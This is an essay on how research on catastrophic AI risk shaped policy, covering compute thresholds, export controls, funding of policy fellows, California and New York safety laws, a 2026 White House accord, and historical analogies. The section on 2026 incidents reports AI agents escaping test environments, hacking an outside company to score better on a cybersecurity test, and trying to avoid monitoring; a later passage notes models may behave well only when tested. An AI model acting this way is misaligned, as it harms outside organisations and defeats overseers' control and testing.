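The second American policy was a compute threshold. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the government when they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³.

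A common rule of thumb shows what these numbers mean:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 17 trillion tokens (pieces of text) would take about 10²⁶ operations. The order also made companies report any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, so the government could learn of the capacity before anyone used it. Running at that speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

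The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The American threshold is ten times higher. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable models had been doubling every six months, a rate at which it would grow tenfold in about 20 months. No publicly known model had passed the American threshold in early 2024, so it was aimed at future systems.

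A fixed compute threshold becomes a poorer measure of danger as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 would take about 10²⁵ a little over three years later. The thresholds are useful mainly because a developer can calculate how much compute a model will use before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

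Researchers also seem to have helped write the order. Matheny left the White House in June 2022 and went on to lead RAND, a large policy research organisation. In October 2023 he told a RAND meeting that its analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

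Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican opponent of the order, questioned RAND's role in a letter to the organization, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He cited a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, and argued that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to the Senate that September. A RAND spokesperson said RAND had only offered initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz's letter is openly partisan and presents the order as a plan for censorship, but Matheny's own remark supports its narrower claim that RAND was involved. The matching recommendations are weaker evidence, because the official made them only six weeks before the order, when RAND may already have been advising the White House.

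### What has survived

Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to a paper by the House Science Committee (2026), an order on "removing barriers" to American leadership in AI followed, and then an AI Action Plan in July. California used the revoked order's 10²⁶ figure in a 2025 law on advanced AI, and the European threshold remains in the AI Act.

Nvidia responded to the 2022 export controls by designing slightly weaker chips for China, which the US government banned a year later. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with its "diffusion" framework, which capped exports of compute to most countries (CNAS 2025). Trump's officials thought this would hurt American sales and rescinded the framework in May.

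In August 2025 Trump reversed a ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China, in exchange for 15% of the revenue. He later approved sales of more advanced chips. His Action Plan did not call for removing existing controls and proposed new ones on components for chipmaking machines. The restrictions outlasted the change of president, but Trump was willing to bargain over particular chips in trade talks.

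Many of the people who understood the export controls have left. The Trump administration closed the National Security Council directorate that helped design them, and the Commerce Department bureau that administers them lost at least 30% of its policy and licensing staff. One former official compared this to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". Researchers who gain influence by taking government jobs can lose it at the next election.

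Sources disagree on whether the export controls worked. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) calls them largely a failure from the start and argues that they harm American companies and security. The Cipher Brief says they bought time but pushed Chinese firms to become self-reliant, as Hwang had feared. Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, according to CSIS.

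These criticisms are partly about enforcement, which is separate from whether a well-enforced ban would reduce danger. The answer also depends on which danger the policy was meant to prevent. Sullivan would count slowing China's military use of AI as success, but someone who mainly fears a reckless race would also ask whether the controls intensified it.

### Who paid the researchers?

Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and prioritizes catastrophic risks. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of CSET's funding. The foundation also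 gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risks, according to Cruz's letter.

Open Philanthropy also paid to place people in government. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profit organisations, which can keep paying them. The Horizon Institute for Public Service uses this arrangement for fellowships in technology policy. Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, and Good Ventures, another Moskovitz and Tuna organisation, gave it $11.8 million in 2023.

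Horizon has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others in the White House and the departments of defence and commerce. One fellow studied export controls at the bureau that enforces them. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written to attract donors, says that everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service.

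The network was small. In her 2019 thesis, Leung thanked Remco Zwetsloot, then an Oxford colleague, for his knowledge of Washington's work on AI. Zwetsloot later worked at CSET and co-founded Horizon.

### The charge of undue influence

In October 2023, Politico brought wide attention to Open Philanthropy's funding of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (summarised in Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). The three senators helping the majority leader with AI legislation each had one of these fellows. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI developers, and his fellow had come straight from the AI company OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrain companies immediately.

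Critics saw a financial conflict of interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and in 2025 the company urged the Trump administration to keep the export controls. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that the industry was putting its own staff in Congress to help write the laws that would govern it.

Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen fellows for their views, and lets the offices that host them direct their work. Some fellows have publicly criticised the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

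Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan while he worked at the White House, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, according to documents the Washington Examiner obtained in 2026. This weakens the simplest version of the charge in his case. The commercial explanation also fits the dates poorly, because CSET's researchers were writing about AI chips in 2020, before Anthropic existed.

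A funder can have influence without giving orders. Open Philanthropy's money let CSET study chips for years, so CSET had trained people and a proposal ready when a new administration wanted both. Researchers who thought discrimination or workers' rights were more urgent had no comparable route into these offices. Outsiders also cannot tell what a fellow contributed. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority for advanced chips, and his office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

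*Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation of former Google head Eric Schmidt, also indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. Congress and the agencies had not hired the technical staff they needed, so those willing to pay for such staff gained access. Five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro.

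Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. That year Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, into his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

### New institutes and a widely read scenario

FHI closed in April 2024 after a long dispute with Oxford's philosophy faculty, which had stopped it from hiring and raising money. Its work continues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began inside FHI and became independent in 2021, and at Forethought, which now studies many of the same long-run questions.

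GovAI has adjusted its advice to suit the new administration. Its *Export Controls and Export Promotion* argues that controls may not be enough to sustain American leadership, and that the government should also promote American AI abroad. Trump's Action Plan took a similar position. But his advisers had their own commercial reasons to want more exports, so the similarity is weak evidence that they used the paper.

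Any influence from Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* would be even harder to detect, because an official who started planning for one of the problems it covers could easily have got the idea somewhere else. A compute threshold is easier to trace because it puts a distinctive number in the law. In Europe, the Centre for Future Generations has published scenarios with ten endings to help policymakers think through their choices, but officials may not read them.

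One scenario that reached a very senior reader was *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It describes companies using AI to speed up AI research until their systems far surpass people. The scenario has two endings, which its authors explained to Lawfare. In one, the developers keep racing and discover too late that their systems have goals of their own. In the other, they solve that problem, and a small committee of company heads and government officials ends up in control.

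Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read the scenario *AI 2027*. Asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it became too dangerous, he said he didn't know, and worried that China would carry on. Some people in the field concluded that he had read *AI 2027* as a story about losing to China, while others were encouraged that a vice president had not dismissed a pause outright. His remarks are evidence that he noticed the warning, but no public document connects it to a decision. Two months later the administration published its AI Action Plan, which aimed at "global dominance" in AI.

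The date in the title of *AI 2027* later became a liability. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI forecasts who had called the scenario a work of fiction, writes in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan reacted angrily when Kokotajlo moved his forecast back. A delay of a few years barely weakens the argument about what could go wrong, but an official who remembers the date may trust the next forecast less.

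*AI 2027* also gave officials no plan to adopt. Kokotajlo and his co-authors supplied one in July 2026, in an essay that Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The essay calls for an international agreement to delay superintelligence until 2040, with a slowdown that the United States and China could each verify. AI companies would have to disclose almost everything about their work except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Kokotajlo told Axios it was worth recommending what would be good even if "your audience is probably not going to listen".

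## Did warnings about catastrophic AI change the law, or did events?

In 2014 Beckstead and Ord asked the British government to watch for extreme risks from AI, but the government did little about them until 2023. The arguments had hardly changed by then, but in November 2022 OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot that let anyone see what the technology could do. The table lists the main public steps on catastrophic AI risk since then.

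| Step | Date | What the text requires | Earlier work behind it | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement | May 2023 | Nothing | A decade of writing on AI risk | Noticed |
| Bletchley Declaration | Nov 2023 | Cooperation, with no binding duties | Research on "frontier" models | On the agenda |
| British and American safety institutes | Nov 2023 | Officials test advanced models | Research on testing for dangerous abilities | Carried out |
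| International AI Safety Report | Jan 2025 | Nothing | Climate assessments, AI safety research | On the agenda |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed Sept 2024 | Safety protocols, shutdown ability, audits | Company safety frameworks, compute thresholds | On the agenda |
| California's SB 53 | Signed Sept 2025 | Published frameworks, incident reports | A state expert report, company frameworks | Adopted, partly carried out |
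| New York's RAISE Act | Signed Dec 2025 | Published frameworks, faster incident reports | The California bills | Adopted |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Audit proposals that California dropped | Adopted |
| White House accord | Sept 2026 | Voluntary controls, audits and board oversight | Corporate auditing, company frameworks | A pledge, short of a rule |

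### A sentence and a summit

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Several hundred AI experts, including heads of major AI companies, signed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The statement did not propose any policy for governments to adopt.

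About a week later Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced an international summit on AI safety. The statement was probably less important than the dates make it look. In April Britain had already set aside £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models. Six days before the statement, Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official account of that meeting mentioned "existential threats".

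Sunak was interested in AI that spring because of ChatGPT, but that doesn't explain why he chose to focus on catastrophic risk, since the chatbot had also raised worries about cheating, copyright and jobs. The idea that AI might threaten humanity came from researchers, though by 2023 the people bringing it to Sunak included the leaders of AI companies.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park that November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

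The declaration concentrated on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and that term is the best evidence in the text that research influenced it. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, that such models need their own rules because dangerous abilities can appear in them unexpectedly. Britain renamed its taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce two months later, and California's 2025 law also has "frontier" in its title. But the paper's co-authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so the use of the term could also reflect companies' influence on the choice of subject.

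### Institutes and summits under new names

Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit, and the United States announced its own institute the same week. Both test advanced models for dangerous abilities, mostly by agreement with the developers, and neither can stop a company from releasing a model.

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred name for AI. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, and this has raised concerns about the center's independence.

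The summits changed in a similar way. The 2025 Paris meeting was about "action" and the 2026 meeting in India about "impact". In India, the American delegation promoted AI exports and rejected global governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Governments that still wanted to discuss global rules had another forum by July, when the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes.

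Both countries changed governments between founding the institutes and renaming them, and the evidence on AI risk did not weaken in that time. Politics clearly determined how governments described this work, but the new governments kept the testing bodies, presumably because they found them useful for national security.

The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, an assessment partly modelled on the IPCC's. Nearly 100 experts from 30 countries worked on the first full edition under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They described an "evidence dilemma", in which early measures may turn out to be useless, but waiting for proof may leave society unprepared.

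The report recommends no policy, but we can trace at least one use of it. The California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 took both its classification of AI risks and the evidence dilemma from the report. It also cited the 2023 extinction statement and, in a footnote about when human-level AI might arrive, the scenario *AI 2027*. So this research reached legislators before a vote. However, the staff were analysing a bill that someone else had already written, so these citations are better evidence of conceptual or symbolic use than of influence on the bill's terms.

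### Why did Newsom veto one bill and sign the next?

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. One of its sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the extinction statement. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training, submit to outside audits and be able to shut a model down. The state attorney general could have held them liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

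On industry advice, Wiener removed a proposed state agency from the bill and made other changes that August, Bustamante writes in a legal newsletter. The bill then passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9. Several technology companies still opposed it, as did the San Francisco congresswoman Nancy Pelosi and the city's mayor, according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom vetos ‘well-intentioned’ AI safety bill*.

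Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill's threshold, based on cost and computation, would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous, and that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he was working with the leading AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and others to produce such an analysis.

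Li and two colleagues led a working group that in June 2025 reported "growing" evidence for risks such as AI-enabled hacking and loss of control. It recommended more openness from companies, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener put these recommendations into SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after his veto. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, this made California the first state with a law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety.

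SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same author, went to the same governor and used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 covers only the largest models, as SB 1047 did, and its main duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. If Newsom's objection to the threshold had been decisive, he would have had reason to veto SB 53 too. SB 53 partly meets his complaint by requiring a state department to review the definitions every year, but the bills differ more in what they demand of developers. SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they manage risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage, but it sets no safety standards.

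Some companies wanted even less. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The bill's sponsors said the working group's principle was "trust but verify", but dropping the audits removed the most obvious way to verify a company's account of itself.

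The working group probably mattered to Newsom, who had asked for evidence and could now cite a report. But despite the group's backing, legislators removed the costlier provisions before the Assembly's final vote of 45 to 7.

### From a research proposal to a legal duty

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for dealing with dangerous abilities before a model has them. For example, it sets out which test result would count as dangerous if a new model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and what protections the model would then need.

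In September 2023 ARC Evals, a non-profit research group now known as METR, proposed that developers publish plans called "responsible scaling policies". Each developer would name the abilities that its current protections could not handle, test for them as its models grew, and stop if the protections fell behind. Anthropic published the first such policy that month and thanked ARC Evals for its help. The policy sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes.

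OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. Governments encouraged these frameworks. Before the Bletchley summit, Britain had asked companies to publish safety policies, and at a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. SB 1047 would have made the frameworks a legal duty backed by liability. SB 53 created a milder duty to write, publish and follow a framework.

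The law's wording shows that its framework requirement came from the 2023 policies. A framework must describe the thresholds a developer uses to identify dangerous abilities, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds", and the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them. It must also cover the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The 2023 policies have the same structure, and the mention of tiers is especially strong evidence of the link. The sponsors' letter to legislators, reproduced by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), describes the duty as in line with companies' voluntary commitments and attributes other details to the working group's report and to a Stanford University index of company transparency.

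SB 53 does not include the promise to stop. Each company sets its own thresholds, and the law does not require it to halt training when a model crosses one. The state can fine a company for breaking its own rules, but not for choosing weak ones. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Research clearly came before the law here, but it is harder to separate from company practice. ARC Evals and Anthropic published in the same month after working together, and many of Anthropic's staff already shared the researchers' fears. Without ARC Evals, companies would probably still have published some kind of safety policy in 2023, because the British government was asking for one. But that policy might well have been a list of general principles, with no tests or thresholds for legislators to copy. The companies made the idea easier to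 require by law, because once the largest developers had frameworks, the sponsors could argue that the law demanded little beyond what these companies already did.

Anthropic supported SB 53, while trade groups representing much of the technology industry opposed it or demanded changes. A company that already has a framework may gain from a law that makes its rivals write one, much as DuPont may have gained from limits on CFCs. That helps explain Anthropic's support, but not why it wrote its framework two years earlier, when no such law was close to passing.

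### The audits come back

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish frameworks, but it gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident, where California generally allows 15 days. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Newsom had called his law a blueprint for other states, and New York appears to have used it as one in place of its own stricter proposal.

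Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Proposals to require such audits had already failed twice in California.

These state laws are the best evidence against the view that only events matter. California and New York acted before the incidents of 2026, and Illinois acted before most of them became public. ChatGPT had made legislators interested in AI, but no disaster had forced them to consider catastrophic risk.

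### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026 the public learned that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had left their test environments and got into other organisations' computers. In the most serious case, known as the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board and hacked an outside company to improve their performance on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed one incident. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in mid-September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

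Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by the end of that month OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, including attempts to escape test environments and to avoid monitoring. The figure is easy to misread because companies run hundreds of thousands of tests, some designed to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model, for example, tried to escape in 1.5% of runs on tasks it could not complete any other way. Most of the episodes had caused no known harm outside the companies.

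The incidents only partly fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, since they were not rare and the news came out over many weeks. But they revealed that harm was possible, and officials learned of the worst ones at about the same time as the public. They also resembled what Bostrom warned of in 2014, a machine pursuing its goal in ways its makers never intended.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and some AI executives called for slower development and stronger regulation. Warnings alone had not been enough to prompt these responses. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

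California's new law, SB 53, was in force by then, but it probably did not require companies to report most of these episodes. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, but only where this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The companies had already published frameworks when the incidents happened. These may have reduced the number of incidents or made them easier to detect, but they did not prevent the ones that occurred.

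### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers each company should have: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duty.

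In early December the companies accepted deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

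One part of the accord comes directly from the incidents. Companies are to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is what had just happened. The accord also mentions cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, which the companies' safety frameworks already covered.

The origin of the four layers is less certain. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, proposed something similar for AI companies in 2022, but he was adapting a model that banks and other large companies already used. Jay Clayton, who chairs the administration's AI task force, previously ran the agency that regulates American financial markets. An official with that background could have arrived at four layers of auditing without reading any AI research.

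Politics may also explain the accord, which came five weeks before the midterm elections, when local opposition to data centres was already troubling Republicans. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. It also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump political committee in 2025. *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (Basu, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll which found that 74% of Americans did not trust AI executives.

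The companies also had reasons to prefer a pledge to a law. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) describes industry leaders preparing for a Democratic Congress, which might regulate them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that companies were taking responsibility.

The incidents seem to best explain why an administration hostile to new AI rules wanted an agreement that month, though the approaching election gave it a reason to hurry. The interests of the companies and the White House explain why the agreement was voluntary. Research had at most a background role. However, the administration had already taken an interest in reviewing advanced models. In a letter of 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies asked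 Trump to publish the voluntary framework behind an executive order of 2 June. While that framework stays secret, outsiders cannot tell what research went into it.

### Two explanations

Those who credit research can argue that researchers had a workable answer ready before Kingdon's policy window opened. Tests for dangerous abilities, published frameworks, incident reports and outside audits had all been proposed before any government adopted them. Few politicians could have invented them in the weeks after ChatGPT appeared or an agent hacked a company. Researchers had also made officials aware that AI systems might escape control. Without that idea, a government could have treated the 2026 incidents as ordinary security failures and told companies to buy better firewalls. The proposals also survived an early defeat. After SB 1047 failed, its author and some of its sponsors returned with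 a bill that passed, and Illinois adopted the audits that California had dropped.

Sceptics can accept those dates and still think research changed little. The warnings had been in print for years, and governments paid attention only after a popular product appeared. The provisions that would have cost companies most then disappeared one after another, including SB 1047's shutdown requirement and New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases. Those that survived largely described what leading developers already did. Even the strongest federal step came only after the hacking, and it left the companies to police themselves. On this account, research provided respectable reasons for decisions that were already settled by events and industry.

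Some critics argue that warnings of catastrophe help AI companies by making their products sound powerful and leaving less time to debate present disasters. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors made this objection in March 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in training the largest models. They wanted governments to address the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power instead. Warnings do not seem to frighten investors away. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described possible "existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) makes the related argument that treating American leadership in AI as a national security issue lets the administration oppose any slowdown as dangerous.

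The evidence that attention to catastrophic risk crowded out work on present harms is mixed. Britain's institute dropped bias from its work when it took up "security". But Newsom wrote in his veto message that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days, so California was plainly able to address both kinds of risk. Trade unions and the children's group Common Sense Media also supported SB 53, alongside organisations that worry about extinction.

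Research explains much of what the state laws contain, while events and company interests better explain when governments acted and how little they demanded. The main disagreement is over whether ChatGPT and the hacking incidents would have led to similar rules without the research. That is plausible for the accord but hard to believe for SB 53, whose thresholds and tiers came from a small group of researchers and the company they were advising.

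### What evidence would settle it?

Early drafts would be the most useful evidence. The first version of SB 1047 and its drafting notes could show whether Wiener's staff started from researchers' text or from their own concerns. Early drafts of the accord could likewise show where its four layers came from. If the outside auditor appeared in a draft written before the hacking incidents, those incidents cannot have been the reason for including it.

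Comparing countries would also help, because ChatGPT reached most of the world at about the same time. Britain moved first, and it had unusually many AI safety researchers as well as Google DeepMind's headquarters. If countries with similar public interest in AI but no such researchers had set up testing institutes on their own, the case that research influenced policy would be weaker. The comparison works only for the months before the Bletchley summit, since many countries copied the idea afterward.

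Another test is whether a requirement survives when companies object to it. The requirement to publish a framework is a poor test because the largest developers were already publishing theirs. Illinois's audit requirement is a better test, but the audits don't begin until 2028. If legislators delay or weaken them before then, as California's did, company interests will look like the stronger influence.

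The accord will provide evidence sooner. The companies agreed to its deadlines a month after the midterms, so the election cannot fully explain their decision. But by then Democrats had won control of the next Congress, and the threat of a federal law had grown. If auditors publish critical findings in a year with no election close and no new incident in the news, a sceptic would find that difficult to explain.

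## How far do the historical cases carry over to AI?

Arguments about how to govern AI often rely on comparisons with older technologies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. Others have asked for a pause in some AI research, like the one gene-splicing scientists observed in 1974. The RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) describes both proposals. The choice of comparison affects which rules people look for, such as treaties if they think of AI as a weapon or technical standards if they think of it as software. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* identifies five stages at which such comparisons can shape a technology and the rules for it.

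### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy starts with accepted similarities between two cases and concludes that they are alike in some further way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) classifies most such arguments as inductive, which means the similarities support the conclusion but cannot guarantee it.

Suppose someone argues that a voluntary pause in training large AI models would hold because the 1974 pause did, since both technologies were new and in both cases researchers themselves raised the alarm about harm nobody had seen. The philosopher Mary Hesse called such resemblances between two cases "horizontal relations", and the connections within one case, such as the reasons the 1974 pause held, "vertical relations". According to *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme*, Paul Bartha later objected that accounts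 like hers rely too much on horizontal relations. The link between the shared features and the predicted outcome matters more.

The 1974 pause held because the field was small, its members broadly agreed on the risks, and everyone expected the pause to be short. AI developers in 2023 had much less in common. An open letter that March called for them to pause, but they ignored it, including many who had signed it. Vermeer concludes that a moratorium is unlikely to work without agreement on the risks.

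The method has also failed within biology. Scientists asked for a moratorium on editing the genes of human embryos, but in 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the first babies born from edited embryos. Other researchers had known about his work and did not stop him. By then the field was larger, commercial interests were stronger, and people disagreed about ethics as well as safety.

Analogies can also suggest ideas, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as related to justifying a conclusion but distinct from it. Gentner (2025) stresses in *Analogy* that people still have to evaluate whatever an analogy suggests. Anthropic borrowed the idea for its "AI Safety Levels" from biology laboratories, but whether the levels work depends on the tests and protections at each one, and very little on how closely AI models resemble microbes.

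### Six features, eleven years later

In her 2015 study of Asilomar, Grace compared gene splicing with AI on six features. She chose them after asking Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell what made work on AI risk look unpromising to him. Each feature makes such work harder, so a past success that shared all six would be encouraging. The last column of the table assesses AI in late 2026 on the same features.

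| Handicap | Gene splicing, 1975 | AI, 2015 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem unlike earlier ones | Partly | Yes | Mostly |
| Few leading scientists worried | No | Partly | No |
| Complicated prediction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remedy useful for little else | Mostly | Mixed | Mostly no |
| Little feedback | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Action fifteen years or more ahead | No | Yes | Mostly no |

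Gene splicing had two clear advantages in 1975. Three of the conference's five organisers won Nobel Prizes, and the dangers they discussed were immediate. Baltimore told Grace that the participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away. The problem was also more familiar than it seemed, since biologists already knew what could happen when a species arrives on a new continent.

In 2015, AI researchers rarely led the efforts to reduce AI risk, and most of those efforts concerned events many years away. Both handicaps have largely disappeared. Many leading experts signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and state laws now cover models that people already use. Many proposed remedies, such as outside audits and better protection of model weights, would also help against ordinary hackers.

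Feedback on efforts to reduce risk has improved too. Grace gives the example of the fear that climate change could stop the ocean current that keeps Europe warm. People can track their effect on that risk by measuring carbon dioxide, even if the current never slows. Similarly, AI developers can count how often a model tries to escape a test environment, then change its training and count again. This helps only if small failures are a good guide to large ones. A model that recognises it is being tested might behave well only during the test.

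On this checklist, AI resembles gene splicing more closely now than it did in 2015. But the checklist leaves out money, international rivalry and control of the technology, and AI is very different from the biology of 1975 on all three.

### What the nuclear comparison can support

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Hatz argues that researchers mostly use the comparison in ways that don't require close similarity. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, look for mistakes to avoid, and cite bold proposals from the past so that bold ones now will be considered. Hatz is responding to critics who say the two technologies are too different for such comparisons.

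The best-known mistake is the Baruch Plan of 1946. This American proposal would have given an international organisation control of the raw materials for nuclear weapons and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. A RAND study that Hatz cites attributes the Soviet Union's rejection of the plan to suspicion that it would preserve American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded in 1968, when each superpower could already destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. The study concludes that rivals are unlikely to accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

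Hatz is right about concepts and bold proposals but overstates the case for the warnings. Inferring that a Baruch Plan for AI would fail requires assuming that China would be as suspicious as the Soviet Union was. That assumption may well be true, but the inference is still an argument from similarity. Hatz's sample was also limited to works that set out to learn from nuclear history, so it was unlikely to include people who think the exercise is pointless.

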